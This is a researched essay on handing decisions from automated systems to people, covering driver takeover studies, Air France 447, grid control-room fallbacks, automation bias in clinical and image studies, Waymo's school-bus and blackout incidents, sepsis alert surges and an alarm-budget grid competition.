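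Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations, when they had taken over earlier in the experiment, and when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task. Requests by sound or vibration also led to faster takeovers than a purely visual request or none. Age had no consistent effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with a 64.7 per cent reduction in takeover time. It associates head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, with a 14.8 per cent reduction.

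These experiments probably make takeovers look easier than they are on an ordinary trip. Participants know they are in an experiment. In the TU Delft study, participants were busy with a memory task, but the request always came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. A driver who has had no request for two hours may be much less ready. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, warns that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

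Some assistance systems require drivers to watch the road, and in ordinary driving many drivers take over from these systems before the car requests it. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) therefore measures the time from the driver's first action to the logged moment when the automation disengages. These drivers have detected the problem themselves, so their times provide little evidence of how well a break-glass trigger would work.

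### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The handover to the crew involved no machine learning. According to the final report by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, the crew had to find out what was wrong while flying the aircraft by hand.

The aircraft measured its airspeed with *Pitot probes*, tubes that face into the airflow. Ice crystals probably blocked them, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and then so did the automatic control of engine thrust. The flight controls also changed from normal to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit.

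| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot in the right-hand seat takes the controls |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot announces that they have lost the speeds |
| About 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning starts |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, and within seconds the stall warning stops |
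| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The crew knew almost at once that the autopilot was off and soon recognised that the airspeed readings were wrong, but they did not connect the faulty readings with the procedure for them. The copilot who was not flying read out the warning messages in what BEA calls a disorganised manner. Meanwhile, the copilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from about 35,000 to 38,000 feet and lost speed.

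The aircraft then stalled: its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The usual remedy is to lower the nose, but the copilot continued to raise it, and BEA found that the crew never diagnosed the stall. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, the aircraft had left the conditions in which it could fly safely. Neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

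The missing data came back within about a minute, but that didn't restore control. By then the crew faced a stall, a different problem from the one that had triggered the handover. A fallback plan that only waits for the data to return would fail in the same way if the situation got worse in the meantime.

The stall warning made diagnosis harder. It stopped when the recorded speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot later lowered the nose, a step toward recovery, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again. Silence could mean either that the stall had ended or that the system could no longer measure it. A separate "cannot measure" signal would have made the difference clear.

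The automation's main fallback was to give control to the pilots immediately, and nothing kept the aircraft steady while they worked out what had happened. Just before the turbulence increased, the aircraft had been cruising with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. Neither that angle nor the thrust setting depends on the Pitot probes, so an automatic system could in principle have held both for half a minute. This might not have saved the flight, since the aircraft was in turbulence and had begun to roll, but it would have let the crew diagnose the problem before they had to fly by hand.

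### What to tell the person

A person taking over needs to know which data are missing and since when, what the system last did, and which options remain. The copilots had to piece much of this together from separate messages, including some about consequences of the failure, such as the loss of automatic thrust. A clearer message might have given the time the airspeeds began to disagree (2:10) and the altitude the autopilot had been holding (35,000 feet), with instructions to keep the nose angle and thrust steady and open the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

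The page to the epidemiologist could read: "Results from 20 of 40 laboratories have been missing since 11 p.m. Yesterday's alert level is still in force. No all-clear has been sent. You can phone the laboratories, issue an alert or extend the hold until 7 a.m." From the starting time, she knows which earlier results she can still trust. The page includes the system's last action because she might otherwise assume that the system had already warned the hospitals. The list of options saves her from searching for a procedure, and the 7 a.m. limit shows how long she has.

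There is better evidence for how to deliver a request than for what to put in it. Many of the driving studies compare sounds, vibrations and displays. The TU Delft request was three beeps and the words "Please Take Over!", which is probably all a driver can use in 7 seconds if the obstacle is visible. An epidemiologist can't see that a laboratory is missing from the data, so the message has to include more information. The case for the four items rests mainly on accidents like Air France 447 and on reasoning about the task. Experiments that varied the content of the message would be valuable.

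### When a grid control room loses its tools

If grid operators lose their data or software, the electricity keeps flowing, but they may no longer know whether the grid could survive the failure of another line or generator. North American rules require them to check this at least once every 30 minutes, in what the industry calls a *real-time assessment*. NERC's *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017) gives examples of how to continue after different losses:

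| What the control room has lost | How it can continue |
|---|---|
| Some data | Use the state estimator to fill gaps, and ask staff or neighbouring operators for readings |
| The assessment tools | Use the tools of a neighbour or of the regional coordinator, or run separate studies based on current conditions |
| All data and tools | Rely on others' tools and separate studies, and send staff to critical substations |

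In the last case, people at substations report what the instruments show. NERC calls them "human RTUs", after the remote terminal units that normally send the readings. This is slower than an automatic feed, but it doesn't depend on the control room's failed system.

Regulators have examined how well operators could do this. FERC (the US federal energy regulator) and NERC (2017) studied eight organisations and cited a cyberattack on Ukraine's grid as evidence that operators need other ways to monitor and control the system. In a later review, staff from FERC, NERC and NERC's regional bodies visited nine grid operators and regional coordinators to discuss what they would do if they lost data or assessment tools.

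FERC (2021) reports that operators were prepared for limited losses of data or tools because they had duplicate systems and data sources. But if a large amount of live data disappeared, or the main tools failed for more than two hours, operators would need alternative data, tools and methods of analysis that still required development. The review also called for accurate backup plans, training to go with them, and consistent timing. It relied on discussions with nine organisations, so it is better evidence of how they had prepared than of how they would perform in a real emergency.

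Operators may spend several minutes trying to restart a failed tool. *Real-time Assessments*, a presentation on the review (Calhoun and Thiry, 2021), recommends setting a deadline for staff to start the backup plan, such as 10 or 15 minutes after the failure. Suppose an assessment is due at 12:30 and the software fails at 12:10. A 15-minute limit would leave operators only 5 minutes to complete the assessment, while a 10-minute limit would leave them 10.

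Calhoun and Thiry also ask what happens if the data link between control rooms fails. A neighbour's software may be working but have no current readings from the grid it is supposed to assess. Both control rooms also have to agree beforehand on exactly what the neighbour will do when the call comes, and practise it.

Losing the tools is not especially rare. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 significant failures of control-room computer systems in 2024, including 27 that involved a complete loss of monitoring or control. An expired software licence was one cause of lost contact between control centres. None of the 42 failures cut off customers or caused the loss of power lines or generation. Between 2020 and 2024, the average outage lasted 77 minutes, long enough to span at least two assessment deadlines but shorter than the two hours that worried the reviewers. However, the average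 includes partial failures, and it is weak evidence of how operators would cope if the tools failed for half a day during a storm.

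## Whether people decide better once they have control

A fallback state gives a person more time, but a handover is worthwhile only if the person then decides better than the system would have. A hospital may know how often its doctors misread ordinary X-rays, but those doctors may do much worse on the difficult ones that trigger a handover. People may also judge a case differently after a machine has examined it.

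### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of human judgement outside a laboratory. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to "screen in", or send for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a model, trained on past reports, that scores each case from 1 to 20 based on the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the risk of removal alone scores 18 or more, the case is labelled a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

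*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that some of the model's database queries returned zeros instead of the real values. A family with a long history of contact with the authorities could therefore look like a family with none. No trigger fired, so the workers saw an ordinary score. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some scores were far too low and others too high.

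The researchers recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their analysis covered 11,802 cases:

| Cases | Share screened in (%) |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66 |
| Cases wrongly labelled mandatory | 57 |
| Displayed score of 11–15, recalculated score higher | Almost 60 |
| Displayed score of 11–15, recalculated score the same or lower | About 30 |

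If the workers had just followed the displayed scores, the two rates in each pair would have been about the same. They were particularly good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. Below the highest scores, they showed little sign of spotting scores that were too high.

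The workers took the model into account. After its introduction, they screened in 71 per cent of the cases that warranted the mandatory label, up from 58 per cent, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45 per cent. Later decisions by social workers also support the workers' judgement. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

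However, the recalculated score is only the model's estimate with the right inputs, so agreeing with it does not prove that a worker was right about a child. Nobody investigated the families whose cases the workers turned down. The workers also screened in 57 per cent of the wrongly labelled cases, well above the overall rate. Some of those families may have been at higher risk than average, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from the label. The study also examined people overruling a model that never handed them its hardest cases, because the workers made every decision anyway.

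### Images that a model could not classify

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested people on cases that a model had handed to them. The images came from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, which the wind often sets off. The model decided whether each picture contained an animal and handed over the 1 per cent it was least suited to judge. The researchers estimated that this would cut the time people spent on a month's pictures from 302 hours to about 3.

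Individual volunteers had previously been right on about 96 per cent of pictures. Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and gave each of them 80 of the handed-over pictures, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. Without information from the model, the participants were right 58.4 per cent of the time.

Judging by the volunteers' usual accuracy, a designer would have expected people to get 46 more pictures right per hundred than the model, but the actual gain was about eight. The comparison is a little unfair, because the participants were new to the task and the selected pictures were slightly harder for the model than the full handed-over set. Still, many of the pictures were difficult for anyone, because the animals were camouflaged, far away or partly outside the frame.

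The researchers also varied what people saw beside each picture. They could learn that the model had deferred, see its guess, or both. The paper gives exact averages for two of the four combinations, and its other averages imply the rest:

| | Model's guess hidden | Model's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not told that the model had deferred** | 58.4% correct | Between 56 and 57% correct |
| **Told that the model had deferred** | 61.9% correct | About 59% correct |

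People did best when they knew only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that these participants expected a difficult picture and concentrated harder, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

Seeing the model's guess without the deferral notice raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on pictures the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures it got wrong. When the model was wrong, people were right only 41.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The effects were unequal partly because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same pictures. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so fewer of them could change their answer after seeing a correct guess.

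These figures give a rough test for when to show a guess. Let a be the gain in accuracy when the model is right, b the loss when it is wrong, and w the share of cases that it gets wrong. Showing the guess helps if:

(1 − w)a > wb, or w < a/(a + b)

Here, showing the model's guess reduces accuracy if the model is wrong on more than 5.1/(5.1 + 8.7) = 37 per cent of the pictures. The model was wrong on about 42 per cent of all the pictures it handed over, so showing its guess would probably have reduced accuracy on the full set too, if the effects were the same size.

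Bondi and colleagues do not expect their exact result to hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise. When two experts who worked with the Serengeti pictures took the same test, the deferral notice helped both, but the effects of the messages combined differently for each.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes a later experiment with 259 clinicians. It compared clinicians working alone, clinicians who saw every AI prediction, and clinicians who saw predictions only when the system did not withhold them as potentially harmful. The study reports that withholding predictions reduced the negative effects of automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition that is present. Some clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction as reassurance. The researchers used the known diagnoses,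 with some deliberate errors, to choose what to withhold, whereas a real system would have to rely on its own uncertainty.

### Long runs of similar cases

Handing over cases can also change how well people judge them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that three common deferral methods pass on a disproportionate number of cases from groups that are rare in the training data. In a collection of chest X-rays, about 3 per cent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods handed over about 10 per cent of all images, they passed on between 38 and 48 per cent of those showing a collapsed lung.

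The researchers then tested how an uneven set affects the people who receive it. They asked 226 participants to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants correctly classified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies when these made up half of the set, but only 62 per cent when they made up 90 per cent. The same thing happened in reverse when most of the galaxies were not smooth.

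This is surprising because research on airport security and cancer screening has found that people tend to miss the *rare* item. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants expected a more even mixture and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. In the uneven sets, participants were more likely to be wrong when they changed their answer after a longer run of identical answers. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a separate test.

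The effect may also be smaller in a hospital. If collapsed lungs were as common among new patients as in the training data, they would make up only 12 to 16 per cent of the X-rays that doctors received, compared with 90 per cent in the experiment. But during an epidemic, a doctor could easily see the same new disease in most of the cases the system hands over. Pesenti and colleagues propose warning people that the mix of cases may be uneven, but they did not test such a warning.

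### Following a machine too readily

The Serengeti participants who accepted wrong guesses showed *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

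| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right (%) | Rated correctly when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The product did not exist, and the researchers chose the error rate, so the figures do not measure how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

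*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, found a much smaller effect. AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong. By the test above, the feedback would be useful overall unless the AI was wrong on more than 74 per cent of the images. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, so the limit was about 58 per cent. Advice can therefore be worth showing on ordinary cases even though it causes some mistakes. After a trigger fires, the AI is likely to be wrong more often, and the same advice may do more harm than good.

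Some experiments probably exaggerate automation bias because their participants had little reason to check the advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the nine tested paid online workers on unfamiliar questions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. However, the mammogram experiment found the bias in radiologists doing a familiar task.

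### Taking over a chemical plant

A person who takes over in a control room usually has to make a series of decisions while conditions change. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Managing the unexpected*, using a simulated formaldehyde plant. They analysed data from 87 participants, most of them chemical engineering students. In each of three scenarios, equipment that did not use machine learning failed, and the participant had to work out what to adjust by hand.

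One group had no special support. A second had alarms sorted by priority, a third also had procedures on the screen instead of on paper, and a fourth had AI advice as well. In the hardest scenario, participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. The researchers used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success:

| Support in the hardest scenario | Bayesian network (%) | Logistic regression (%) |
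|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 31 |
| Prioritised alarms | 52 | 38 |
| Prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures | 36 | 43 |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures and AI advice | 31 | 45 |

All three kinds of support were better than none in every model, but their ranking differed between models and is uncertain because each group had only 21 to 23 people. When Amazu and colleagues compared error rates directly, the only significant difference in this scenario was between no support and prioritised alarms. The AI advice made people faster in the two easier scenarios but brought no clear improvement in the hardest one.

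The experiment also provides some evidence on the *out-of-the-loop problem*, in which people lose track of a process because they only supervise it. An operator who has watched a plant run itself for hours may not know which valve moved last or whether a temperature was already rising. After taking over, she has to work this out before deciding what to do.

Amazu and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they understood the situation. Once added to the logistic regression, these ratings were the strongest predictor of success, ahead of workload and scenario. Participants who had just done well may have rated their understanding more highly as a result, so the ratings are not independent evidence.

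That result shows how closely awareness is linked to success, but not how much awareness people lose by supervising. In the two easier scenarios, the fault began 60 seconds after the start. A direct measurement would compare operators who take over after a minute with similar operators who take over after several hours. The Air France 447 crew had been in their seats for longer than a minute, but the false speed readings and confusing warnings make it impossible to isolate the effect of supervising.

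### Losing manual skill

An operator can also understand everything the automation does and still have lost the ability to do the job without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before their clinics began using AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards.

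If the patients were comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in six more of every hundred patients. But the study was not randomized, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference.

Some evidence points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later performed better than those who learned without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in individual ability could easily have produced the result. Both findings could also be right. Software that points out adenomas could teach a beginner what to look for, while an experienced doctor who starts to rely on it may search less carefully.

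### Training, independent information and practice

The usual reply to these problems is that organisations can prepare people better, and the evidence is strongest for giving them *independent information*. The hotline workers could listen to the call and read the original records, including some of the history that the model had received as zeros. The Serengeti participants had only the picture that the model had already failed on. These studies differ in many other ways, but the contrast makes sense because a person is more likely to catch a machine's mistake if she can consult something that the machine did not use or did not receive correctly. The outbreak agency's epidemiologist did this when she phoned the laboratories.

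The benefit of training is less clear. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but experience takes years to gain, and their advantage may reflect who stays in the profession. At the simulated plant, neither training nor familiarity with the task helped predict success once the researchers accounted for awareness and workload. Most participants were students with similar backgrounds, so the study could easily have missed a benefit.

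A narrower kind of training would teach people when the machine tends to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. For the Serengeti pictures, this could mean telling people that the model is right on 97 per cent of pictures overall but wrong on about four in ten of those it hands over. If they knew only the overall figure, they might reasonably trust its guess.

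Practice without the automation should help preserve manual skill, but none of these studies tested it as a remedy. The hotline workers had learned to assess calls before the county introduced the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe this helped the workers, and ask whether those hired later would do as well. They could not answer this with their data because every worker had access to the same model and records.

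A group of clinics could directly test the effect of practice by having half of its doctors, chosen at random, work without AI one day a week. The test would need about 820 examinations without AI from each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 28.4 and 22.4 per cent, and more if results varied a lot between doctors.

### A robotaxi and a school bus

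Remote advisers may have less information than the machine they are advising. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and contacted a remote assistant about it. The NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that the bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law required traffic to wait.

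The Waymo car, which had no passengers, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other vehicles passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and another vehicle followed it, but nobody crashed.

On these facts, the assistant's answer was wrong. But the NTSB describes its information as preliminary and has not determined a probable cause. Its account does not include what the assistant could see, how long they had to answer, or how much weight the car's software gave to the reply. It is too early to attribute the incident to human error alone.

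The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, about a month before this incident. The NTSB does not say whether remote assistants were involved in the earlier cases.

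The car's fallback, waiting behind the stop line it had effectively set, was safe and had few drawbacks. If passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should move only when the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1 per cent. If that chance starts at 50 per cent and assistants are wrong one time in 100, a "No" lowers it only to 1 per cent. The car should therefore keep waiting until it has better evidence, such as a clear view of the stop arms folding back.

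## When too many requests reach people at once

The Waymo car in Austin could have kept waiting behind the school bus with little harm. Waiting does far more harm when hundreds of cars stop at once and one small group of people has to respond to them all.

### Why triggers fire together

On ordinary days, a company can base its staffing on the average number of requests. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars sends an average of 100 requests a minute, for unrelated reasons such as a badly parked lorry or a misplaced traffic cone. If the requests are independent, the number usually varies by only about 10 from one minute to the next. A team that can answer 140 a minute would receive more than that in about one minute out of 15,000, or once every ten days.

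In a crisis, requests are no longer independent, because many share a cause. One power cut darkens hundreds of traffic signals, and every car that reaches one may send a request for the same reason. In an epidemic, a hospital's detector may flag hundreds of patients with the same new disease. The average number of requests on ordinary days is then a poor guide to how many people the organisation needs to handle them.

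People may also answer more slowly in a crisis. Doctors fall ill, grid operators are busy with a storm, and unusual questions take longer than routine ones. Delays can also create new requests. A car that stops in a junction to wait for an answer may block the car behind it, which then needs help too.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company, cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, according to its first account of the incident, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They had worked well in smaller outages.

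Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions until an assistant answered, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or return them to depots. It resumed service the next day, except in places that still had no power.

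The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the driving software could usually handle them. The confirmation checks failed because too many cars sent requests at the same time.

City officials gave a different account of the early part of the blackout. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, the head of San Francisco's emergency department, Mary Ellen Carroll, said her staff had trouble with the cars almost immediately. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

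SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline. Firefighters and dispatchers knew which cars were in the way, but they had to wait in a second queue to tell the company.

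### Counting the stopped cars

SFCTA writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but that figure counts stoppages. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stoppages between noon and 11 p.m., when only 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area, so some cars must have stopped more than once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the company's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000.

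California defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stoppages were unrelated to dark signals, since cars also stopped because of heavy traffic or other people's erratic driving. The total therefore overstates how many stoppages the confirmation checks caused. It is also a poor measure of disruption, because a car that blocked a junction for two minutes counts the same as one that blocked it for an hour. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

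More than 96 per cent of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals, including at least two by first responders. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives Waymo's count as 62 retrievals by the company's own crews or tow trucks and two by first responders. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

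### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also tell the cars that a whole region is blacked out, so the cars need fewer confirmations. The company told the hearing that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training, introduced a system for handling the most important problems first, and improved staffing for major incidents. It would not say how many extra people it had hired.

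From 1 July 2026, a state law required robotaxi companies to connect first responders with a person within 30 seconds. A useful test would simulate a surge in requests, because a company that meets the limit on a quiet day might still miss it during a blackout.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should go further and demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could darken signals, block roads and damage the phone network at the same time, so a remedy designed for dark signals would solve only part of the problem. Waymo's cars have since had trouble in less extreme conditions. On 4 July 2026, according to KQED, more than 30 of them got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for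 hours.

### How a queue grows

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The numbers on the night of the blackout may have differed.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates of what happened in San Francisco. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can clear 140 a minute, more than the usual 100. Then a power cut adds 100 requests a minute about dark signals, and the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes the power returns and demand falls back to 100 a minute.

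| Minutes since the power cut | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 300 | 2.1 |
| 10 (power returns) | 600 | 4.3 |
| 15 | 400 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 200 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |

The power cut lasts ten minutes, but the delays last 25 because the agents can answer only 40 backlogged requests a minute on top of the new ones. The company also has little time to react. A car that sent its request three and a half minutes into the power cut would be stopped for two minutes, including the 30 seconds for the answer itself.

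If the questions are harder than usual and take 45 seconds each, the agents can answer only 93 a minute, and the queue would grow even at normal demand.

A real queue would eventually limit itself, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't drive on to the next dark signal and send another request. But waiting cars also block the traffic behind them, and in this example a fifth of the 3,000 cars would be waiting after ten minutes.

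The cost of delay in the handover rule should also include the delay that a request causes for other cars.

Suppose a car sends an unnecessary request just as the power fails. It gets an answer immediately, but until the queue clears, every request after it waits an extra 1/140 of a minute. There are 3,500 such requests (2,000 during the power cut and 1,500 afterwards), so the other cars lose a total of 3,500/140 = 25 minutes. On a quiet day, the same request would probably have delayed nobody.

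### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Hospitals had a similar problem with alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used AI system, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the model's score as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. The university's hospital used an alert threshold of 6.

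These were risk alerts. They did not signal incomplete data or hand over a decision that the model would otherwise have made, but they competed for staff attention in the same way as break-glass requests would.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at hospitals in four health systems, with no more than one per patient per day. They lined up the data by the date of the first COVID-19 case:

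| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9 |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9 |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11 |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15 |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21 |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23 |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, while daily alerts rose by 43 per cent from 953, an increase of 410, or about 17 per hospital. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled to 21 per cent, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer of their healthier patients. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14 per cent. The rest of the rise came from the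 additional alerts.

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization. Its nurses had reported a rise in alerts that felt "untenable", according to Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study. He says more alerts may have been warranted because the remaining patients were sicker, or the model may have become less accurate because the new disease changed the mix of cases, a problem called *dataset shift*.

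Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study can't show which explanation matters more. They add that even correct alerts might have had limited value, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and COVID-19 is viral.

The pause relieved the nurses, but it also removed any useful warnings, which can be dangerous. Hospitals could instead have kept the number of alerts at its old level, about 40 a day in an average hospital, by sending only those with the highest scores. This would have protected the nurses' time, but if the additional alerts were correct, about 17 patients a day in each hospital would have needed attention and had no alert.

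### A competition with an attention budget

An *attention budget* limits how many warnings a system may send to an operator in a given time. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that included one. About 100 participants entered programs, called agents, to run a simulated power grid. The final test had 24 week-long scenarios, divided into five-minute steps. A simulated opponent disconnected a power line about once a day, for two to eight hours. A scenario ended early in failure if the grid could no longer meet all demand.

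An agent could warn the operator that it expected to fail and name one of three areas of the grid as the source of the problem. Each alarm used one point from an attention budget, which recovered by 1.5 points a day and could never exceed three. An agent could therefore send at most three alarms in a row, and then had to wait 16 hours before sending another.

The organisers wanted alarms to arrive 35 minutes before a failure so that an operator had time to study the problem, but they accepted anything from about 10 to 60 minutes. An alarm less than 10 minutes ahead would leave too little time, and they considered one more than 60 minutes ahead too vague to be useful.

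An agent received 100 alarm points for a scenario without a failure and lost 200 for a failure without a valid alarm. If it failed after a valid alarm, its score depended on the timing and the area. With *a* as the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure, the paper prints this formula:

score = 100 × (1 − |35 − a| / 25) × F

F is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it named the wrong one. The published results, however, fit a squared penalty:

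score = 100 × (1 − ((35 − a) / 25)²) × F

An alarm 45 minutes ahead that named the wrong area scores 40 points under the printed formula and 56 under the squared version. The results list 56, which matches the squared version. That version penalizes small timing errors less.

The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of running the grid determined the rest. The two leading agents had these results:

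| | Winner | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Scenarios completed without failure | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm (%) | 1.5 | 10 |

The winner sent fewer alarms but warned of more failures. It used a neural network and simulations to look for a series of up to four actions that would relieve an overloaded line, and raised an alarm only if it found none. The second agent relied more on fixed rules and reacted quickly to any overload. In one scenario it sent its last alarm more than an hour before the grid failed and had no budget left for another.

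Even the winner's warnings were not very precise. It ran the grid for about 132 simulated days, so it must have sent roughly 80 alarms to give valid warnings of five failures. Some of the other alarms may have pointed to real dangers that the agent later escaped. The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid warnings from the two agents named the right area. The winner's alarms for the three failures it did not warn of in time came only 10 minutes beforehand.

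Luck also helped. In two scenarios, both agents sent their last alarm at about the right time partly because they had run out of budget. Marot and colleagues think the agents would probably have sent more alarms if they could.

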